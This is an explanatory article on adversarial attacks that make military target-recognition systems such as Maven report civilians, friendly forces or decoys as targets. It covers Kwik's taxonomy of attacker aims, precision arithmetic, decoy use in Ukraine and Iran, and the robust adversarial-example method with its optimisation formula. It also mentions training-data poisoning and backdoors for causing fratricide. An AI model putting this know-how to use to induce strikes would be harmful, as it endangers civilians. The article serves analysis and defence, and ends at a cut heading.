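# Attacks that make civilian objects or friendly forces appear as military targets

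## How a recognition system reports a target, and what a false report is

Automatic target recognition uses software to find and label military objects in sensor data, such as a tank in a satellite photograph, a launcher in a radar image, or a person in drone video. Newer systems use machine learning, in which engineers train a model on many labelled images instead of writing rules by hand. The model then labels new images, and some of those labels can start a process that ends in a strike.

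Most research on fooling recognition systems concerns evasion, which makes a system miss a real target or mistake it for something harmless. Camouflage is the oldest form of evasion. The opposite attack makes the system report a target where there is only a civilian object, a friendly unit or nothing of value. A false report that someone causes on purpose is an induced false positive. The deployer is the party whose system or weapon makes the mistake. The deceiver is the party that induces it, and may be an enemy, a third party or a nominal ally.

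The best-documented system in use is the US military's Maven Smart System. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to drone video, and the data company Palantir later built the system as the project's main platform. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, US forces used the platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that year's war with Iran.

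### From sensor to strike

One summer evening in 2020, at an army base in North Carolina, a program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps agreed, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to a Bloomberg account relayed by OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). The old tank, which sat on a training ground, is a useful example to follow through the chain because it looked like a military target but no longer functioned as one.

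The chain starts with the sensor. A satellite camera turns light from the ground into a grid of numbers. The resulting image doesn't show anything smaller than the camera's resolution, anything under a roof, or anything that happened before or after the exposure. A tank with a crew and a derelict one without an engine can look nearly the same.

The trained model, called a detector, then searches the grid for patterns that resemble its training examples. For each candidate it outputs a box, a label from a fixed list and a confidence score, often between 0 and 1. The labels that can lead the deployer to consider a strike, such as "tank" or "launcher", make up the target class. Because the list is fixed, the detector will either miss a kind of machine that was absent from its training images or give it the label of something it resembles. An analyst who receives "tank, 0.8" cannot tell from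 this output whether the turret, the tracks or the shadow produced the score.

A score of 0.8 for a tank indicates how strongly the pattern in the image matches what the model learned. It can be read as an 80 percent chance that a tank is there only if testers have checked that about eight in ten detections with that score were correct on images like the one being analyzed.

The system then applies a threshold set by the deployer, passing on the detections that reach it and hiding the rest from the operator. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional walk-through by Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, describes software that rates residents from 1 to 10 for their likelihood of belonging to an enemy army and classes everyone at seven or above as a member. Under such a rule, a man who scores seven gets the same classification as a man who scores ten.

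A detection that clears the threshold needs a location. In Maven's early trials, a Navy and Marine Corps tool called Minotaur supplied the coordinates and placed the object on a map, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. The map also shows the output of other sensors. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had 179 data sources feeding its version of the platform in 2024, according to CSIS. Strictly, fusion means combining the reports of several sensors into one judgement, but the word is also used when software lays video, radar and signals intelligence over one map and a person combines them. A single symbol on that map can hide conflicting reports from two sensors. Whether a second sensor corrects a mistake or repeats it depends on the kinds of errors each one makes.

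A person or a piece of software then nominates the object, which means putting it forward for attack. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform, lists the steps that the corps rehearses: finding potential targets, identifying and locating them, narrowing them to the lawful ones, setting priorities, assigning targets to firing units, and firing. By nomination, the tank is an entry in a list, with a label, a position and a priority. That entry may omit much of the doubt from the earlier stages.

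People review a target before the strike, and in practice they check at more than one point. In Maven Smart System, a detected object appears inside a yellow box on the analyst's screen, and the analyst confirms or rejects the label and passes on only that decision. According to CSIS, an operator can then compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack from the same interface and watch the effects through surveillance feeds. Those feeds may include the one that produced the original detection.

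### False positives, false negatives and precision

A false positive is a report of a target when the object is not a target. A false negative is a real target that the system fails to report. Both terms depend on what the object actually is, so a report can be false even when its label fits the image perfectly.

During the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in October 2019, near the village of Barisha in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, identifies the occupants as three farm labourers on their way home. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim, and Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson.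 If the account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and the false positive arose later, when people took the vehicle for a hostile one. An object's status can also change while its coordinates stay the same. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported that the school in Minab, Iran, that a missile struck in 2026 had once been inside a military compound.

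Testers turn these counts into rates, and two of the rates are easy to confuse:

- The false positive rate is the number of false reports divided by the number of objects that are not targets.
- Precision is the number of real targets reported divided by the number of all reports.

An analyst reading a report needs precision, because it measures how likely the report is to be true. The analyst can't work this out from the false positive rate without also knowing how common real targets are in the area. For image detectors, the false positive rate is also hard to calculate. A patch of bare ground can trigger a report, so there is no natural count of "objects that are not targets", and testers often count false reports per image or per square kilometre instead.

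The threshold affects both kinds of error, missed targets and false reports. Suppose most launchers score high and most lorries low, but a launcher half under trees scores 0.4 and a lorry with an awkward load scores 0.6. No threshold sorts these two correctly. At 0.7 the system misses the launcher, at 0.5 it misses the launcher and reports the lorry, and at 0.3 it reports both. Lowering the threshold can only add reports, of real targets and of anything else that scores in the same range.

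An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. A region holds 10,000 vehicles, of which 10 are missile launchers. Sensor A reports 90 percent of the launchers and 1 percent of the other 9,990 vehicles. It therefore makes 9 true reports and about 100 false ones, so its precision is 9 out of 109, or about 8 percent. The table adds a higher and a lower threshold for the same sensor, also with invented figures.

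| Threshold | Launchers reported | Launchers missed | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 6 | 4 | about 10 | about 38% |
| Sensor A as described | 9 | 1 | about 100 | about 8% |
| Lower | 10 | 0 | about 500 | about 2% |

Finding the tenth launcher requires the lower setting, which produces about 400 more false reports. A commander who fears a missile launch more than a wasted strike may still prefer that setting.

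A report from Sensor A is very informative but still a poor reason to fire, because launchers are rare. Before any report, the odds that a given vehicle is a launcher are about 1 to 1,000. The sensor is 90 times as likely to report a launcher when the vehicle is one as when it isn't, so a report multiplies the odds by 90, to about 1 to 11. When real targets are rare, a small error rate on everything else produces more false reports than true ones, even without deception. If 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles were launchers, the same sensor would give 900 true reports and 90 false ones, a precision of 91 percent.

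Some military planners rely on this reasoning. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview about her book, Manson describes an argument she has heard about a war in the western Pacific. Once commercial ships have had time to leave an area, the argument goes, nearly every vessel still there is hostile, so an algorithm that can detect only that a vessel is present may be good enough. This depends on the area really being clear of non-hostile ships, and Manson adds that a force in that position must be careful about its own ships.

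The figure that most often reaches the public is accuracy, which usually means the share of all objects that a system classifies correctly. Accuracy can be high even when most of a system's reports are false. Sensor A classifies about 9,900 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, so it is 99 percent accurate, but eleven of every twelve reports it makes are false. A system that never reported a target would be 99.9 percent accurate on the same vehicles.

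### Published accuracy figures for fielded systems

Public figures are few, and most come without enough detail to show which rate they express.

The oldest figures come from Maven's first combat trials, in December 2017, when analysts in the Middle East ran the software on video from a small ScanEagle drone. According to a Defense One report that UAS Vision republished, the software identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60 percent of the time after a few days, and about 80 percent of the time after just over a week and several updates. These figures are not precision or false positive rates, and they don't measure whether the software could tell if the people and cars were hostile.

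*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in the early period, when special operators in Somalia were among its first users. This figure comes closest to a precision because it counts errors among the detections, and it implies a precision below 50 percent. It does not necessarily contradict the 80 percent from the Middle East, because the place, the software version and probably the measure were different.

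Later figures are no easier to compare. Press accounts from 2024 of tests with the 18th Airborne Corps said Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, against 84 percent for the corps's human analysts, and did worse away from the desert terrain that dominated its training data. The same year Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, gave the system a "C". AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey* reported his description of checks every 90 days, in which staff stand over the analysts and compare results with a baseline from 2020. He said the results improved each time but gave no numbers. Recognition aboard autonomous drones is a harder problem than labelling satellite images at a command post. Manson told Bateman in March 2026 that the software for it "has not been successful".

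The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took charge of Maven's imagery work in 2023. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says the software distinguishes objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". The agency has accredited two models, one of them from Maven, under formal evaluation criteria, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. Defense Daily's *NGA Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Models* quotes the agency's director defining accreditation as an evaluation of a programme's methods for developing and testing models. Accreditation is a useful check on those methods, but it does not give outsiders an error rate.

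Figures for speed are easier to find. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports, citing Manson, that the number of targets rose from about 1,000 to 5,000 a day after the military added large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to the platform. If the precision of the platform's reports stayed the same, the number of false reports would also rise fivefold.

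Outside the United States, the most widely cited figure concerns Lavender, an Israeli database that links Palestinian men to armed groups. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* gives it a "10% false positive rate" without citing a source. In the vehicle example, a 10 percent false positive rate in the strict sense would produce about 1,000 false reports. If the phrase instead means that one report in ten is wrong, there would be only one false report alongside 9 true ones. The figure can't be relied on until it is clear which of the two its source measured.

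Casualty records cannot supply the missing error rate for Maven's software. US strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there in December 2017, and Shabibi finds no evidence that the software made targeting more accurate. But Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* notes that changes in US policy also contributed to the rise.

### Accidental and induced errors

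Every figure above is for accidental errors. A test produces such a figure by running the system on a sample of images and averaging the results, and the average holds only for images like those in the sample. Even without an attack, the images can change in ways the sample did not cover. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's models were not adapted to snow or to tanks, Manson told Bateman, and engineers retrained them overnight. Soldiers Probasco interviewed had seen an algorithm perform worse as the weather changed.

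Unlike snow, a deceiver looks for a model's weak points. Sensor A's 1 percent is an average over ordinary vehicles, which can hide large differences between them. Nearly all of the vehicles might almost never trigger a report, while a hundred or so trigger one on almost every pass because of their shape or load. A deceiver can use one of those hundred, or alter another vehicle until it triggers reports as often, and a false report on that vehicle may then be almost certain. The 1 percent is still correct as an average for the vehicles tested, but a low accidental error rate doesn't prove that the system resists deception.

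Induced errors can also be hard to notice among accidental ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a deceiver adds 20 worthless objects to the region and Sensor A reports 18 of them as launchers. False reports rise from about 100 to about 118, and precision falls from about 8 percent to about 7. A deployer who watched only the overall figures might attribute the change to chance. But unlike the accidental reports, which occur wherever the lorries happen to be, these 18 occur at places and times the deceiver chose.

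## What the deceiver wants: wasted fire, a strike on a protected site, or fratricide

The same kind of error in the same model can send a missile into an empty field, a market or the deployer's own tank. Each outcome helps the deceiver in a different way. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) sorts attacks on military AI by what the attacker hopes to gain. Kwik, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, drew up the classification to work out who is responsible for the harm. It also has a practical use, because the aim determines how precisely the deceiver has to control the error.

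### Four aims

Kwik calls it a military false positive when the deployer's system identifies the deployer's own forces as hostile. The deceiver hopes for fratricide, a strike by a force on its own side or its allies. In one of Kwik's examples, the deceiver poisons the system's training data, or tampers with it, so that the system labels the deployer's tanks as enemy tanks. In another, the deceiver distorts what a remote operator sees until the operator approves a strike on a friendly compound. The deployer loses both the munition and whatever it hits, and the deceiver doesn't have to use its own weapons.

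In a civilian false positive, the deceiver aims to harm civilians. The military value of this is less obvious, and Kwik explains it mostly in political terms. Weaker parties have often attacked civilians to break up an alliance or turn the public against a war. If the deployer's own weapon kills the civilians, much of the anger falls on the deployer, which may have to retire a whole fleet of weapons that otherwise work well. In a counterinsurgency, it may also lose local support. The deceiver's gain probably depends on keeping the deception secret for a while. A deployer that could prove within a day that its enemy had arranged the deaths might turn some of the anger back on the enemy.

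A deceiver who only wants to draw fire away from its own forces doesn't care whether the system shoots at a bus or a tree, as long as it doesn't shoot at the deceiver's tank. Kwik calls this an agnostic false positive. Each one can waste a munition, or time the deployer could have spent hitting a real target. Kwik compares it to the false intelligence Britain used to mislead German bombers in the Second World War. These attacks can still harm civilians, since some of the buses will have passengers.

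The last aim, random drop, is to cause errors of any kind. The system might fire into the sky, miss a real soldier, shoot a civilian or stay motionless, and any of these would satisfy the deceiver. Only some of these errors are false positives. Kwik compares random drop to using smoke against a guided bomb, which may then hit its target anyway or land in a populated area. It is a poor way to get a particular result, and is mainly useful for making the deployer lose trust in the system and switch it off, either because it no longer works well enough or because the deployer can no longer be sure of using it lawfully.

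These gains are theoretical, since Kwik argues for them from older kinds of deception and invented scenarios. He also assumes that the deceiver is fighting the deployer and wants a military advantage, so his scheme doesn't obviously cover a third party that wants two other states to fight each other.

### How this differs from evasion, hacking, false protection and decoys

Kwik's scheme has a fifth entry, the false negative, which corresponds to evasion. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, makes the same distinction between stealth, which hides a real target and produces false negatives, and deception, which uses decoys to produce false positives. Both can serve the same end, since a tank survives if no missile is fired at it or if the missile goes somewhere else. A deceiver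 can also combine them, as in Kwik's example of soldiers who cross a street undetected while the enemy's system fires on its own side.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They tested only stealth and left deception for later work, so their conclusion doesn't cover attacks that induce false positives. Other fields have had good reasons to neglect such attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing models against attack, gives the example of malware detection, where users worry about malicious programs that pass as harmless but may not care about harmless ones disguised as malicious. False positives matter more when the detector is connected to a weapon, because they can kill someone.

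A deceiver has less control over a weapon than a hacker who takes over a drone and can choose what it fires at and when. The deceiver changes only what the system detects. The system still follows the deployer's settings, and the deployer can still switch it off. A backdoor comes closest to a takeover. It is a hidden response that someone plants during training and sets off later with a chosen trigger. Kwik suggests that a good backdoor could briefly give the deceiver command of a whole fleet, because the fleet's machines probably all run on the same model.

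Feigning protected status does the opposite of these attacks by making a real target appear protected. In Kwik's title example, soldiers wear sunglasses that cause an enemy's corrupted system to label them as civilians. He also asks what would follow if the system labeled them as Red Cross personnel. The law has its own rules on feigned protection, which raise separate questions.

Decoys and induced false positives overlap but are not the same. A decoy is an object that someone builds or places so that people, machines or both will mistake it for a target, while an induced false positive is a mistaken report from a detection system. A dummy launcher that the deployer's system overlooks is still a decoy, but it has produced no false positive. If a model misreads the pattern on a shopping bag as a rifle, that is a false positive, but nobody would call the bag a decoy, because no person would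 take it for a weapon.

A pattern that exploits a quirk of one model may be obvious nonsense to an analyst who looks at the same picture. But a good decoy copies the features that make a real launcher recognisable, so it may fool the analyst as well as the model. Retraining the model to ignore the decoy also risks teaching it to ignore real launchers.

Decoys can also have purposes outside Kwik's list. Ynetnews' *Not just missiles and jets* describes inflatable aircraft that Israel and the United States set out at their bases before their first large strike on Iran in 2026. The decoys were meant to mislead Iranian analysts about what the forces were preparing to do, not to draw fire.

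### Four cases at the boundary

The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), a shorter presentation of Kwik's classification, opens with a fictional massacre. A force called Alpha occupies a small town and guards it with AI-controlled sentry guns, which have never mistaken a villager for a soldier. One Friday, the guns kill dozens of people coming home from the market. All the victims were holding turtle figurines that a vendor had given away that morning. Alpha withdraws the guns under media pressure. Weeks later, its investigators conclude that its opponent, Beta, had 3D-printed the figurines with a pattern that made the guns' software classify them as rifles. The figurine comes from a real experiment at MIT.

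Kwik classes this as a civilian false positive because Beta wanted the villagers dead. Beta didn't control the guns, but it changed the label on one small object, and the guns' rule that a person with a rifle is a combatant then led them to treat the villagers as combatants. Alpha also lost faith in a weapon that had worked well until then, which is the effect a random drop is supposed to have.

In a very similar scene in his longer article, a force makes an enemy system classify handbags as rifles near a busy market, but its motive is to draw fire away from its own soldiers. If a row of barrels would have served that force just as well, the false positive is agnostic, even though the same people may die. An investigator who had only the bags and the gun's log could not tell which motive the force had. Testing the gun would not reveal it either, because a test can measure only how often the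 pattern works.

Kwik's banners raise the same problem. A deceiver hangs inconspicuous banners on buildings, which may be residential apartments, and the deployer's system wastes ammunition on them. An inhabited apartment block is a protected object, meaning that the law of armed conflict forbids attacking it. A report that it is a target is therefore an induced false positive, whatever the deceiver intended. If the deceiver wanted only to use up ammunition, the aim was agnostic, but the deceiver could hardly have failed to expect deaths, and Kwik's legal analysis depends on that expectation.

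A dummy tank parked beside a school is harder to classify. The system reports a real tank because someone set up a decoy to fool it, so the report is an induced false positive. But the system may have labelled the school correctly, and the children are in danger because the blast could reach them or the missile could miss. Better recognition of schools would help only if the deployer then used that information to hold fire. A real tank in the same spot would put the school in the same danger without any false positive.

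In the fourth case, a deceiver makes the system detect dozens of civilians on the empty roof of a military compound. Kwik classifies this as a false negative because the deployer cancels an attack on a real target for fear of excessive civilian harm. It looks like a false positive in the ordinary sense, since the system reports people who don't exist, but "civilian" isn't in the target class and the report makes a strike less likely. The deceiver has falsified the estimate of what else a strike would hit, which isn't quite evasion because the deployer still knows that the compound is there and what it is.

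### The arithmetic of wasted munitions

Wasting the enemy's fire can be attractive because the deceiver may spend far less than the enemy loses. In an invented example, a deceiver spends 500 dollars altering a worthless vehicle so that the deployer's system reports it as a launcher. The deployer fires a 60,000-dollar missile in 30 percent of such cases, so it loses an average of 18,000 dollars per alteration, 36 times what the deceiver spent.

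Suppose human review stops nine in ten of those shots. The chance of drawing a missile falls from 30 percent to 3 percent, and the average loss falls to 1,800 dollars. The deployer loses far less than before, but still 3.6 times what the deceiver spends. To bring the average loss down to 500 dollars, review would have to stop 35 of every 36 shots, or about 97 percent.

The 1,800 dollars also leaves out the cost of review. In the scenario that Zhang and colleagues use, people can analyse only a small share of the incoming intelligence, so AI sorts it and people confirm the positive detections. False positives then take up so much of their time that the deployer has to ignore the AI. If each check takes ten minutes, 120 induced reports a day take up 20 hours of reviewers' time, whether or not anyone fires. The reviewers' wages are far less than the price of a missile, but a real launcher may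 drive away while its report waits for review.

However many vehicles the deceiver alters, it can't make the deployer waste more missiles than it has. Suppose the deployer has 200 missiles, worth 12 million dollars in total, and expects to need 150 of them for real targets, one for each. Wasting the first 50 costs it only money, but each missile wasted after that leaves a real target standing. Without review, the deceiver needs about 167 altered vehicles to use up the spare 50 missiles, at a cost of about 83,000 dollars. With review, it needs about 1,667 vehicles, at a cost of about 833,000 dollars.

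So the average of 18,000 dollars overstates the effect of a very large campaign and understates the loss of a missile that the deployer can't replace in time. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute made the second point in 2022, when he said that a Russian Kalibr cruise missile fired at a fake launcher in a field can't be used against a Ukrainian city, according to AlterNet's *How Ukraine's 'fleet of decoys' have 'outfoxed' Russian forces* (2022). US defence officials said at the time that Russia was running low on precision-guided missiles, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian servicemen are using HIMARS mockups as decoys*. A deployer in that position would presumably demand more evidence before each shot, which would save missiles but also spare some real targets.

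The 30 percent is unlikely to last either. Zhang and colleagues point out that induced false positives give the deployer examples it can immediately use to retrain its model. They estimate that a software update takes hours, while the time needed to notice the attack depends on luck and on how often someone checks. A strike on a worthless vehicle leaves wreckage and video to examine, so this kind of attack should be discovered sooner than evasion, in which nothing visible happens. The missiles already fired are still lost, and retraining may not help much against a good decoy.

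### Decoys in current wars

Both sides in Ukraine use decoys, and reports from that war are the closest available evidence on whether cheap false targets draw expensive weapons. Little of this evidence is specific to recognition software, because a drone pilot or an analyst can also mistake a dummy for the real thing, and much of it comes from people with a reason to exaggerate.

In the best-confirmed single case, a drone from the elite Russian unit Rubicon hit a full-scale replica of an F-16 fighter at an airfield in central Ukraine in January 2026. Open-source analysts and the Russian unit confirmed that the aircraft was a decoy, according to SOFX's *Russia's Rubicon Drone Unit Strikes Decoy F-16 at Ukrainian Airfield*. The unit's admission is credible because it had little reason to invent a strike on a dummy. Euromaidan Press' *Russia just blew up a fake F-16* (2026) puts the airfield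 about 200 kilometres behind the front, so the decoy used up a long-range weapon.

A more famous figure comes from a much weaker source. In August 2022 a senior Ukrainian official told the Washington Post that wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Kalibr missiles in a few weeks. Euromaidan Press' *Masters of illusion* (2024) prices a Kalibr at 6.5 million dollars, so the total would be at least 65 million. But the official was anonymous and spoke for the side that benefits from the story.

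Some evidence from the same weeks also suggests that Russia hit decoys. Army Recognition's *Ukrainian army reactivates World War 2 trick to deceive Russian drones* quotes an American diplomat who said that Russia claimed to have disabled more HIMARS than the United States had sent. The Pentagon said that all 16 were still working. If the Pentagon was right, Russia's claimed kills were false. Russia may have hit decoys, but it may also have missed or made up the claims, and outsiders could not tell which.

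The same uncertainty affects aircraft. EurAsian Times' *Ukraine 'Admits' Russia Shot Down 24 Fighter Jets In Just 5 Days* reports that Russia claimed to have shot down 70 of Ukraine's Su-25 attack jets, though Ukraine had about 30 before the war and the open-source website Oryx counted about 17 losses. Some observers attribute Russian overcounting to decoys, but exaggeration could also explain it. After a Russian missile attack near the port of Yuzhne in 2024, Russia reported hitting Patriot air defence systems, but the commander of Ukraine's air force replied that they were decoys, according to the Oman Observer.

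Claims about cost usually leave out the decoys that nobody hits. Yurii Ihnat, speaking for Ukraine's air force, compared an Iskander missile worth up to 4 million dollars with a decoy worth up to 25,000, according to Ukrinform's *Iskander missile costs up to $4M*. At those prices, a missile fired at a decoy costs 160 times as much as the decoy. If only one decoy in twenty drew a missile, the attacker would lose an average of 200,000 dollars per decoy, or 8 times the decoy's price. The actual share of decoys that draw missiles isn't public. *Masters of illusion* describes one volunteer team that sent about 200 replicas of the Stugna anti-tank missile launcher to front-line units without military oversight. Ukraine's General Staff refused to comment on its use of decoys.

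Figures for Russian decoys are similarly incomplete. A Daily Telegraph investigation found Chinese firms selling inflatable jets, tanks and missile launchers, some of the aircraft for only a few hundred dollars, and at least $121.8 million of Russian imports from China under the customs code for such products. TechRadar's *Russia is turning to Chinese-made inflatable tanks, jets and fake airfields* explains that the code also covers camping and sports goods, so the total doesn't show how much Russia spent on decoys. The manufacturers advertise models that imitate the heat and radio signals of real equipment, but the advertisements don't prove that the models do so. Decoys can be useful even if they never draw a missile, because part of their purpose, according to El Español's account of the same investigation, *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026), is to make Ukraine devote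 intelligence effort to checking every target.

Some decoys fail. Russia had placed flat imitation aircraft at many of its air bases and put debris on some of the imitations to make them more visible to weapons and radar satellites. Ukrainian drones avoided the imitations when they attacked several of those bases in June 2025, according to *Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers avoided decoy aircraft* (Africk). Analysts at the intelligence company Janes identified 22 real aircraft damaged or destroyed in the attack.

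The largest count of decoys is for drones. Russia launched 5,131 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in December 2025, of which 3,065 were strike drones, according to Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. The remaining 2,066, about 40 percent, were classed as decoys. Ukraine also uses decoy drones to open paths through Russian air defences, two Ukrainian military sources confirmed in Euromaidan Press' *Russians discover Ukraine uses decoy drones, just like them*, but it hasn't published how many. These figures show how much effort goes into drawing fire from air defences, but not how many interceptors the defenders wasted.

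In the 2026 war with Iran, decoys also made it hard to know how well the bombing was working. The Israeli military reported that it had disabled 70 percent of Iran's ballistic missile launchers by the sixteenth day, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. About five weeks into the war, Ynetnews reported that US officials were unsure how many of the launchers they had counted as destroyed were decoys. The Insider raised a similar doubt about an Israeli count, because the confirmed targets included decoys and obsolete launchers. It also reported that Iran had acknowledged the deaths of more than 50 launch operators, which suggests that many strikes hit working launchers.

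In a hypothetical case, an air force believes its enemy has 400 launchers and reports destroying 280, so it expects 120 to remain. If 80 of the 280 were decoys, 200 actually remain. The deceiver has made the air force waste bombs and underestimate the next attack.

Stories about decoys can be false. A widely shared image appeared to show US strikes in Iran had hit aircraft painted on the ground. SEE Check's *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* found that the image was AI-generated, and Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral "Satellite" Images* rejected the claim that Iran had confirmed using painted decoys.

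### Why a chosen error is harder to produce than any error

In machine learning, a targeted attack, or targeted misclassification, forces a model to give one chosen wrong label; the term does not refer to aiming a weapon. In an example from Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, a targeted attack on a picture of a cat succeeds only if the model gives the chosen label, such as "dog", while an untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any label except "cat". *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, uses the term in the same way for detectors that search a whole scene, where a targeted attack might make the model identify an object as a particular class. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023) reports that targeted attacks are harder and succeed less often.

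This is mostly because fewer outcomes count as a success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that altering a lorry makes the detector err on 80 of 100 passes. It reports nothing on 50, a bus on 20, and something in the target class on 10. A deceiver who wants any error succeeds 80 times, but one who wants to draw a missile succeeds at most 10 times. If the deployer fires only at launchers and 7 of those 10 are reported as tanks, only 3 are left. Those detections must still clear the threshold and pass any review that follows.

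The deceiver may also need to control which object the system misreads. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of research on attacks against machine learning, treats this as a separate choice and warns that authors have used "targeted" for both. An attack can require a particular wrong label, a particular object, or both. Applied to Kwik's four aims, the distinction gives roughly this order, from easiest to hardest:

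| Aim | Error the deceiver needs | Successes the deceiver needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random drop | Any error on any object | Enough to destroy the deployer's trust |
| Agnostic false positive | A target-class label on anything that isn't a real target | Many, if the purpose is to use up munitions |
| Civilian false positive | A target-class label on civilians or on a place where they are | Possibly one |
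| Military false positive | A hostile label on the deployer's own forces | Possibly one |

Kwik also ranks the civilian and military aims as harder than the agnostic one, because they need a specific output. The label may be the same, since "rifle" would work for a barrel or a villager's bag, but the deceiver has less freedom to choose the object. A deceiver who only wants wasted shots can try many objects and keep whichever the model misreads most easily, while one who wants civilian deaths has to use things that civilians will carry or live in.

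Fratricide is even harder to cause, because the deceiver usually can't paint patterns on the deployer's tanks and has to poison the training data instead. Kwik notes that the deployer would soon notice if its systems tended to destroy each other, so the deceiver probably needs a backdoor that stays inactive until the chosen moment. Even then, the deceiver usually can't see which label the deployer's system has produced.

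All else being equal, a deployer should expect attempts at random drop and agnostic false positives more often than attempts at the other two. They aren't necessarily the most dangerous, because some aims need many successes and others need only one. A pattern that draws fire once in a hundred attempts is nearly useless for emptying an enemy's stock of missiles. But if 300 people each carry an object with a 1 percent chance of drawing fire, and the chances are independent, the probability that the gun fires on at least one person is about 95 percent. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because 300 copies of one figurine carry the same pattern, and a gun that misreads one will probably misread many.

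## How an image model is made to see a target that is not there

A trained image model uses the pixels of a picture to calculate a probability for each label on a list. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the correct label more probable. An attacker can instead leave the model unchanged and use a program to adjust the picture in small steps until a label the attacker has chosen becomes the most probable. The altered picture is an adversarial input, which is an object, image or signal altered to make a trained model give a wrong output.

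The experiments that established the method date from 2017 to 2020, and detectors have changed a good deal since. The experiments still help explain what makes a false target easy or hard to produce, but their success rates apply only to the models the researchers attacked, and a current military system could do better or worse.

### Making a chosen label the most probable

Altered images that work on a screen often fail in the real world. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Natural AE*, attribute this to the camera and to changes in distance, angle and light. A deceiver can't control any of these, because the deployer decides where the sensor goes.

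Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with the problem by putting those changes into the search. Their program simulates many views of the same object and scores a pattern by how well it does across all of them. It looks for the altered pattern x′ that gives the highest value of:

E[ log P(y | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here y is the chosen label, such as "rifle", and t is one set of viewing conditions, so t(x′) is the altered object as a camera would record it from one angle and distance in one kind of light. P is the probability that the model gives to the chosen label, and E is the average over all the viewing conditions. The second half of the formula keeps the change small by penalizing how different the altered object looks from the original, x, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

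The logarithm heavily penalises a pattern that fails from some views. Suppose one pattern gives "rifle" a probability of 0.9 from the front and 0.01 from the side, while another gives 0.4 from both. The first has the higher average probability, 0.455 against 0.4, but its average logarithm is lower, about −2.4 against −0.9, so the search selects the second. This better suits an attacker who doesn't know where the camera will be, since 0.4 is enough as long as no other label scores higher.

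A search for evasion would only have to lower the probability of the true label, without raising any particular other one.

Athalye and colleagues tested their method on a public classifier, a model that gives a single label to a whole picture. They took 1,000 photographs and picked a wrong label for each at random. After they altered the photographs, the model gave the chosen label in an average of 96.4 percent of simulated views, compared with 0.01 percent for the unaltered photographs. A test on ordinary pictures would therefore have put the risk of that particular error at about one in ten thousand.

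Solid objects were harder. The team put altered surface patterns on simulated models of ten objects, including a car, a dog and a barrel, with 20 random labels for each. The success rate averaged 83.4 percent but varied widely across combinations of object and label. The team then printed two of the objects, a turtle and a baseball, in colour and photographed each 100 times from different viewpoints.

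| Object and chosen label | Chosen label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier had labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. The table also shows that causing a chosen error was harder than causing any error. An attacker who wanted only to hide the baseball would have succeeded in 90 of 100 photographs, but one who needed the label "espresso" would have succeeded in 59.

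In his story about sentry guns, Kwik turned Athalye and colleagues' turtle into a market vendor's figurine. The attack was much easier in the experiment than it would be in the story. The researchers had full access to the classifier, which had to give some label to whatever it was shown. The guns would have had to pick out a small object in a villager's hand on a cluttered street. Athalye and colleagues also found that the change to an object's appearance generally has to be larger and more visible to work under a wider range of conditions.

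### Making a detector report an object

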